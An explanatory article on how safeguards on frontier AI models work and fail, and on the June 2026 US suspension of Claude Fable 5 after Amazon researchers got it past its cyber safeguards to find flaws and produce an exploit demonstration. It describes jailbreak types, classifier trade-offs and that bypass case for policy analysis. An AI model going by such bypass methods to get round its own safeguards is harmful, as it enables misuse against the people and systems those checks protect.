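# Safeguard robustness of frontier AI models and its weight in government decisions about their developers

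## How safeguards on frontier models work and how they fail

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests, and many can also operate software for a user. The skills that make these models useful to programmers and biologists can also help someone break into a company's network or develop a weapon. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are any measures that stop or limit harmful use.

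In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, after a report of a way round its safeguards. People disagree about how much good safeguards should protect a developer from government action. The answer depends partly on technical facts: what each safeguard examines, what it can miss, and what "good" can mean for a defence that nobody claims is perfect.

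### One request through the layers

Suppose a user pastes in the source code of a login program and asks a model to find its security flaws. The user may have written the program and want to fix it, or may have copied it from a company they intend to attack. The wording can be the same in both cases.

Developers can check the account behind a request before processing it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards keep risk low. That developer verifies users' identities, largely so that banned users cannot easily return under a new name. Developers can also give some users more access than others. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number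 of trusted partners for defensive work. OpenAI similarly reserved the most advanced cybersecurity features of its Astra model for a small group of testers, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026).

An identity check shows who holds an account but very little about what that person will do with it. If a trusted user has poor security, someone else can also gain access through their account. Even establishing identity can be difficult. The June order barred foreign nationals from the two Claude models, and Anthropic, which said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, suspended both for everyone.

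The login request next goes to an input classifier, a separate AI system that is usually smaller than the main model. It estimates how likely a text is to be dangerous and blocks it above a set score. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. Those rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. When a request is blocked on Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model. An input classifier can miss a harmful purpose that becomes visible only across several requests or accounts, and in the login case it cannot determine who owns the code.

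If the classifier lets the request through, the main model may still decline. Developers train models to refuse by giving them examples of good refusals and then rewarding the answers that human raters, or other AI systems, prefer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. An unusually worded request can therefore still draw out an answer that the training was supposed to suppress. If developers push the training harder, the model may start to decline legitimate requests, such as ordinary medical questions.

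An output classifier checks the answer while the model is producing it and can cut it off partway. It can also miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff on classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes an "exchange" classifier meant to close this gap by judging question and answer together. The team compared it with the older pair of classifiers, which judged them separately, through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards. The older pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, roughly half the rate, though a rate based on two failures is uncertain. The exchange classifier needed about 50 per cent more computation, so the team put a lighter screen in front of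 it that passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. The final version saves more computation because the first screen reuses numbers the main model has already computed while producing its answer.

In the last layer, automated tools and human reviewers search past conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. The developer can then ban accounts, alert the authorities or retrain the classifiers, but by that time the user already has the answer. This layer also depends on keeping records, which many customers resist. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that detection requires data stored long enough to compare across time and accounts. For that reason the company introduced a 30-day retention rule with Fable 5, which businesses in regulated industries found hard to accept. OpenAI began testing a system meant to spot misuse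 patterns without retaining customer data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). By September 2026 Anthropic had dropped its requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

Since every layer has gaps, developers stack them so that one can catch what another misses, an approach they call defence in depth. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes the aim as limiting the impact of any individual safeguard's failure. For example, if three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. In practice the misses are partly related, because a disguise that fools one classifier may well fool another trained on similar examples. Layers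 add the most protection when they examine different things. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence of this. Classifiers working on the model's internal numbers and classifiers working on the text appeared to pick up different signals, and combining them worked better than using either alone.

### Why cybersecurity is hard to police

Many fields contain dual-use knowledge, which serves both defence and attack. Much of the daily work in cybersecurity is dual-use, because to repair software, defenders look for the same flaws that attackers exploit. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories in a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

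| Category | What places a request there | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Offers far more to attackers than to defenders | Creating ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Routine for security professionals, with high potential for harm | Writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
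| Low-risk dual use | Tends towards defence | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Repairing a flaw that someone has already identified | Allow; a block is probably an error |

The line between the two middle categories is the hardest to draw. Anthropic acknowledges that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose authorization. A classifier given only text usually lacks this information or has only the user's word for it.

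The login program request is also hard to classify because it counts as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaws and as high-risk if only Fable 5 could. The user's message can't settle which applies, because that depends on which flaws the code contains and what other models can do. A rival's new release can suddenly move a whole class of requests from high-risk to low-risk.

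The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models and their safeguards, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other kinds of misuse than for biological misuse. It suggested that fields with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend without losing useful functions. That is probably only part of the reason, because developers have also put more effort into safeguards for biology, and the institute says effort is the main cause of differences in robustness between systems.

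### The safety margin and its price

A developer can choose to block more of the requests that might be either harmless or dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block on purpose. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so a mildly disguised dangerous one is more likely to be blocked. Anthropic says it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

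Suppose a classifier receives 100 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. It gives each a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks every request that scores at or above a threshold. The figures in the following table are all invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of all blocks that hit harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
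| 0.8 | 20 | 100 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5,000 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 15 more attacks but blocks 900 more harmless requests, or 60 for each extra attack caught. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches only 4 more attacks and blocks another 4,000 harmless requests, or 1,000 for each. Missed attacks are called false negatives, and blocked harmless requests are called false positives. Because harmful requests are rare, most blocks are false positives even when the classifier is fairly accurate.

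A low rate of missed attacks means little unless we also know how much harmless traffic the developer blocked to achieve it. In their early comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues controlled for this by setting each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1 per cent of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the classifiers withstood attack.

A better classifier can reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms, unlike a lower threshold. Anthropic's first generation of weapons classifiers refused 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic. The 2026 version flagged 0.05 per cent and was harder to defeat in the company's own tests. However, those classifiers cover a narrow subject, and their low false-alarm rate does not carry over to a field where attackers and defenders make the same requests.

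Fable 5's biology safeguards show how much legitimate use a safeguard can block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and in its own testing the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Everyday health questions benefited most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development. The announcement gives no figure for how many dangerous requests the narrower classifier misses.

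### Jailbreaks, robustness and capability

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards; some sources call it a bypass. Jailbreaks differ greatly in what they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only requests inside the safety margin, where the output was probably harmless anyway. It classes all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor, though it has an obvious interest in doing so.

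A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry about these jailbreaks most because an attacker who has one can pursue a long task without having to defeat the safeguards again at every step. Clymer and colleagues count a jailbreak as universal only if it makes the model answer any question exactly as it would without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues start from a looser definition, which requires the technique to work consistently on a majority of the test questions in one field. The meaning of a developer's statement that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore depends on which definition the test used.

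Robustness is the effort needed to defeat a safeguard. Testers usually express it in hours of work. The AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes of an expert's time to break one system's biological safeguards and more than 7 hours to break those of another system released six months later. Clymer and colleagues propose a fuller measure, a curve for each tester that plots time spent against the number of harmful requests answered. The developer then compares this effort with what an attacker is likely to spend. In their example, the attacker is a lone novice with less than $30,000. A safeguard that deters such a person may do little to slow a criminal group or a state, so anyone reporting robustness needs to specify the adversary.

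Robustness is separate from capability, which is what the model could do with no safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capability but very different robustness. OpenAI also separates the two in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra. The company rated the model "Critical" for what it can do in cybersecurity, given the right tools and access, and strengthened its protections in response. More capable models are not automatically more robust. In data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The effort the developer had put into its defences mattered more.

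Jailbreaks that get past a model's safeguards can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, on graduate-level science questions. It answered 74 per cent correctly under normal conditions, 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32 per cent under another. The gap between the two jailbreaks concerned the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's performance less.

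### Why nobody promises perfect resistance

Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues write that no defences are perfectly robust. Developers have an interest in lowering expectations, but outside evidence supports this claim. By the time of its trends report, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

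Safeguards fail partly because of how they are designed. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, where an attacker may still be able to extract it. Classifiers estimate probabilities, so only a threshold that blocks everything is certain to catch all harmful content. Testers can try only a sample of possible prompts because the range has no practical limit. A programmer can often correct a software flaw at a known place in the code, but Anthropic notes that jailbreaks are less straightforward to discover and patch.

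Safeguards also become easier to defeat after release, because many more people attack the model than tested it, and they share what they learn. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly. It also lists "maintenance safeguards", meant to keep the others effective, as a separate category. In practice these include cash rewards for reported jailbreaks and frequent retraining of the classifiers. Clymer and colleagues go further and make the speed of response part of the safety argument. Their developer must notice that risk is rising, and correct it or restrict access, before it crosses a limit set in advance.

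All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on computers it controls. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy, switch off the classifiers and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer cannot patch that copy later. The cost of building a model with a given capability has also tended to fall quickly, so an ability that only a few guarded systems have today is likely to appear later in systems with weaker protection or none. The AI Security Institute therefore values strong safeguards for the delay they create, sometimes called an "adaptation buffer", which gives defenders time to prepare before the same capability becomes cheap and widely available to attackers.

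## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing. This programme gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest model to find and repair flaws in their own software. Before the release, according to SC Media, only about 200 organisations could use a model with these hacking skills. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

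| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General release | Release to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone by about 10 p.m. | Off for everyone by about 10 p.m. |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce approves access for some US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Access returns | Still limited to selected partners |

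Accounts of the outage's length differ because they cover different periods. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, counts 18 days from the order to its withdrawal. Fable 5's users waited 19 days, until 1 July, and the first Mythos 5 partners received approval after 14 days.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

The finding that led to the order came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards while testing the model in the week of its release, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott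 Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those from other developers. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of what happened that Friday differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without describing it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The Decoder instead reports that the 90 minutes began after the written order arrived at about 5.20 p.m. In an X post reported by Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its lead official on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak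 or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

Sacks's version and Anthropic's can both be largely true. Anthropic already knew of Amazon's finding and could have begun work on a fix, but it may not have known whether that finding was the government's whole concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, Anthropic said only that it believed a report it had reviewed was the basis of the order. It added that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

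The two sides also disagree about whether the government had accepted the launch beforehand. A source close to Anthropic first said the company had given notice several times and officials had not objected. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials complained that the company had released the model despite knowing that someone might jailbreak it.

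### What the Amazon researchers found

According to Anthropic's post of 30 June, the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its 12 June statement, the company had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and had described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

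The exploit demonstration makes the finding harder to dismiss, because Anthropic classifies writing an exploit as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. Anthropic nevertheless called the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work.

To support that judgement, Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, and it named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If these results are right, an attacker who used the technique on this particular code gained nothing that cheaper models could not provide.

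In Anthropic's own comparison, weaker models found the same simple flaws, but this does not establish whether the technique would get more out of Fable 5 on harder software. To test that, researchers would have to try the technique on targets that defeat the weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it has published no such experiment. Its post also gives neither the number of attempts nor the success rates.

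Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response was disproportionate to the findings. Her opinion is expert but not very independent, since Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, on the government's side, claimed the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The public therefore has a fairly detailed account from Anthropic, which has the most to lose, but only brief, alarming statements from the officials who acted against it.

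The two sides disagreed partly because they were judging different things. Amazon had shown that a user could get Fable 5 to do work that its safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic's comparison addressed how much that work would help an attacker. A safeguard can fail without much consequence, and officials who heard of the failure on Thursday night had little time to find out how much this one mattered.

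### The order and its legal basis

Export controls let a government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied them to Anthropic through an "is informed" letter, which lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company that it now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately and need no public consultation. The bureau had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

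Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Foreign persons included foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not lawful permanent residents. US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on 16 June.

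Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

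Lawyers doubted that either provision was broad enough to support the order. The military intelligence rule concerns specified countries, but the order applied equally to a hospital in France and a programmer in Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick never identified the military intelligence uses he had in mind.

It was also unclear whether using Fable 5 counts as an export. A user sends text to Anthropic's computers and receives text back, while the model's weights stay where they are. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls, and companies had since relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Mayer Brown observes that such a bill implies the department did not already have this power.

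The government could have replied that access might eventually transfer some of the technology, because a foreign developer can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this argument weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program in machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the original code. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested another reply, that some of the model's answers might count as technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items.

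Rozenshtein considered the order's legal framework plausible on its face. He explained that if only certain dangerous answers counted as exports, the government could justify blocking all foreign access only by showing that Anthropic's filters did not reliably stop those answers. Evidence about the filters' robustness would then bear directly on whether the order was lawful.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the order a week later.

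A ban based on nationality is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same technique. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the ban probably applied to foreign nationals because the only legal tool immediately available worked that way. That fits the events of 12 June, when officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone before Lutnick sent his letter.

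### The reasons officials gave

The letter contained no explanation, so the government's reasons are known only from what officials told reporters and posted online. One official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to remain locked down until the government's own national security systems were hardened, which might take a few weeks. Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in its response to the warning (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

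These reasons require different remedies. A better classifier could deal with a particular jailbreak, but it would not repair government computers and might not restore officials' trust in the company. The wish to harden systems first resembles the argument for an adaptation buffer, in which safeguards give defenders time. In June, officials evidently wanted more time than they expected Fable 5's safeguards to provide.

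The National Security Agency was urging emergency export controls before Amazon's discovery and even before Fable 5's release, according to Herrera and Nolan, who cited the *Washington Post*. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that were to receive its earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, one of them a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to the company said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

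Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought to bar the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and for controlling autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the June order was related to that dispute. The available evidence cannot show how much the dispute influenced the order, but the dispute makes it harder to treat the order as based only on an assessment of Fable 5's safeguards.

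One official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On this view, a developer faced controls because of its underlying model's capability, and the jailbreak mattered because it appeared to give the public access to that capability. Anthropic disputed this link between the jailbreak and the capability through its comparison with weaker models.

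### The new classifier and the agreement

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, where they met Commerce officials on 15 June. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. The talks were at an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Two days later, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access, including a joint method for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger. Meanwhile, more than 100 security experts and executives had signed an open letter asking for an end to the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

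During the talks Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. That figure does not measure how the classifier would perform against a new technique, or against someone who studied the classifier to adapt the old one. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

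Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can do everything shown in the Amazon report. If so, the new classifier did little to stop an attacker who wanted those particular results. It may still block related requests for which Fable 5 would have been more useful, and the government could cite it as a specific fix. It also interrupted programmers more often.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when it imposed the order. CAISI does not appear to have published its results or repeated the judgement in its own name. The department's nearest public statement is a post on X, reported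 in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, in which Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The post confirms a review and an approval, but does not include how strong the safeguards were, what CAISI tried, or what result would have led to a refusal.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

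- For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, so that they can test them before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
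- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary common standard for security and evaluation.

Some of this continued existing practice. Anthropic had worked with the US government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and says the government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The government's early access now explicitly covers safeguards as well as models, and Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators.

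Lutnick's letter of 30 June lifted the licence requirement. Baran reports that the decision rested on Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The letter also referred to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. On this account, Anthropic's continuing cooperation mattered at least as much as how well its classifiers worked, and the department could restore the controls if the company failed to report a problem, even if the safeguards had worked.

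### Why the less protected model returned first

Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but access to it was restored first. In a 26 June letter quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access to Mythos 5, in a report published by CNA as *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*.

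Lutnick's "appropriate safeguards" probably referred mainly to control over who could use Mythos 5, since Anthropic had deliberately left the model with fewer classifiers. The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved partners. The order of 12 June had been written entirely in terms of nationality, but the government apparently stopped treating the nationality of an organisation's staff as an obstacle once it knew and accepted the organisation.

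The partners' work may also have mattered. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials said that hardening important systems had to come first, and these organisations could use Mythos 5 to find the flaws that needed repair, so withholding it would have delayed that work.

Fable 5 may also have had to wait for its new classifier and for CAISI's tests. Nothing public rules this out, and it would mean that safeguards did count in the decision about the public release. The sequence is consistent with a government that sets different requirements for different releases. A developer serving a hundred vetted organisations can rely heavily on knowing them, but one serving hundreds of millions of people knows little about most of them and has to rely on classifiers, refusals and monitoring. Evidence that those safeguards are robust therefore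 matters most for a general release.

### The effect on later releases

On 26 June, the day of the partial approval for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The government approved access customer by customer, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web (2026). The Next Web called this the first American frontier release under a government-managed access list.

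The request followed concerns at two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. TechSpot (2026) reported that the administration wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before malicious actors and foreign governments could use the models. None of these accounts mentions a jailbreak of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the safeguards on Sol, the most capable of the new models, as its most robust to date. It also said it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in them, but these assurances were not enough to secure an immediate general release.

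Officials might have asked OpenAI for a staged launch even without the June directive, since President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation on frontier releases ten days before Fable 5's suspension. But by 26 June every developer had seen the government force a model off the market within a day, which must have made a voluntary request harder to refuse. An official had also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

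A delay before launch was much less disruptive for OpenAI than a recall, because no customer lost a tool already in use. The company called the preview a "short-term step" towards broader availability within weeks. However, the criteria for admission to the preview remained unclear, as did the terms that had satisfied the government in Anthropic's case. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, noted that the Anthropic settlement, conducted through private letters, had produced no published standard for starting or ending such an intervention. It warned that companies may become less open about vulnerabilities if openness leads to recalls.

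## The case for counting strong safeguards in a developer's favour

One response to the events of June 2026 is that a developer's safeguards should count in its favour. On this view, before ordering a model off the market over a jailbreak, a government should weigh how much the jailbreak helps an attacker and how well the developer has otherwise guarded the model. Anthropic and a group of security professionals both made similar arguments within two days of the suspension, though they disagreed on some important points.

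Anthropic made its case on the evening of 12 June in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. On 14 June a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, sent an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Over 40 people had signed by that evening, including Katie Moussouris and Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The total later reached 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

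In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris said she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the Amazon report. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The other signatories can speak with authority about how defenders work, but their signatures add little to what is known about Amazon's finding.

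### A rule that every model would fail

Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Because no known safeguard resists every attack, a rule that one narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall would catch every model, however carefully its developer had guarded it.

The government may have had a narrower rule in mind. An official had said that other companies' models fell below the level set by Mythos, so the rule could have been that a model with skills at that level must have no known jailbreak. In June 2026 such a rule would have stopped Fable 5 without affecting most of the industry. It would have applied to other US developers only as their models reached that level.

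Halting a release can also be reasonable. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it explained that it had kept its first Mythos model from the public in April because it wanted safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse before offering such capabilities to everyone. The company had therefore already accepted that a very capable model should stay off the market until its safeguards are good enough. The Decoder noted during the dispute that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death" in fields such as biology.

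The fact that every model would fail could support leniency or strictness towards all developers. It mainly counts against punishing one developer for a defect they all share.

It also limits what officials can learn from hearing only that a model was jailbroken. Suppose someone finds a narrow jailbreak within a week in 95 per cent of well-guarded models and in every badly guarded one. If an official first thinks a model is equally likely to be well or badly guarded, hearing of a jailbreak should raise their estimate of the chance that it is badly guarded from 50 to only 51 per cent. These figures are invented, but the result is similar whenever almost every model has a narrow jailbreak.

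Officials can learn more from the details of a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported that Moussouris found Amazon's technique easy. An easy bypass is some evidence of a weak safeguard, but she denied that the technique was a bypass. In her account, Fable 5 declined to review code for security problems but helped to repair it, and the researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps, which is the kind of work defenders do every day.

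### What an attacker gains

A jailbreak adds little risk if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. In its statement, Anthropic said that Fable 5, with its safeguards in place, posed risks comparable to those of models already in use. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

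The two arguments give safeguards very different weight. Anthropic said at launch that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's skills to cause serious damage. It also says that Mythos 5, the same underlying model, is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If so, the added risk stays small only while the safeguards block access to those skills. By the signatories' account, there is much less to protect, so an official who believed them would have little reason to credit Anthropic for its safeguards.

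Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real and helps both security teams and attackers. He said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete attack that ran without human help. He also said that users could not give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, this difference must come mostly from the safeguards. Stamos's defence of Fable 5 therefore depends on those safeguards withstanding more ambitious attacks than the one Amazon demonstrated.

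Some security professionals criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". They are at least in tension, because if other models can do the same work, defenders can use those models too.

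### What defenders lose

The signatories complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Defenders need to fix each flaw before someone exploits it. Such an order may slow law-abiding companies more than criminals or foreign governments with their own models. Stamos told Axios that it was dangerous for the United States to shut down its best tools because China was using and stockpiling vulnerabilities.

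How much a defender lost depended on which model it had been using. The partners in Project Glasswing lost the less restricted Mythos 5. Other defenders had only Fable 5, which already sent much security work to Opus 4.8. The order left Opus 4.8 running, so a hospital's security team looking for flaws might have noticed little change. The hospital's programmers probably lost more, because Fable 5 had been the strongest public model for repairing and rewriting large programs.

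That loss could still matter for security. *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (Security Point Break, 2026) quotes Jeff Williams, founder of the software security organisation OWASP, as saying that AI was finding vulnerabilities on an industrial scale while "most organizations still remediate at human speed". Under those conditions, better search tools alone add to the backlog of known but unrepaired flaws. A model that writes and tests repairs could reduce it. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had taken one day to make a change throughout a 50-million-line program at the payments company Stripe, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months. One customer's result on a different kind of task is weak evidence about security repairs, but it suggests what defenders might gain.

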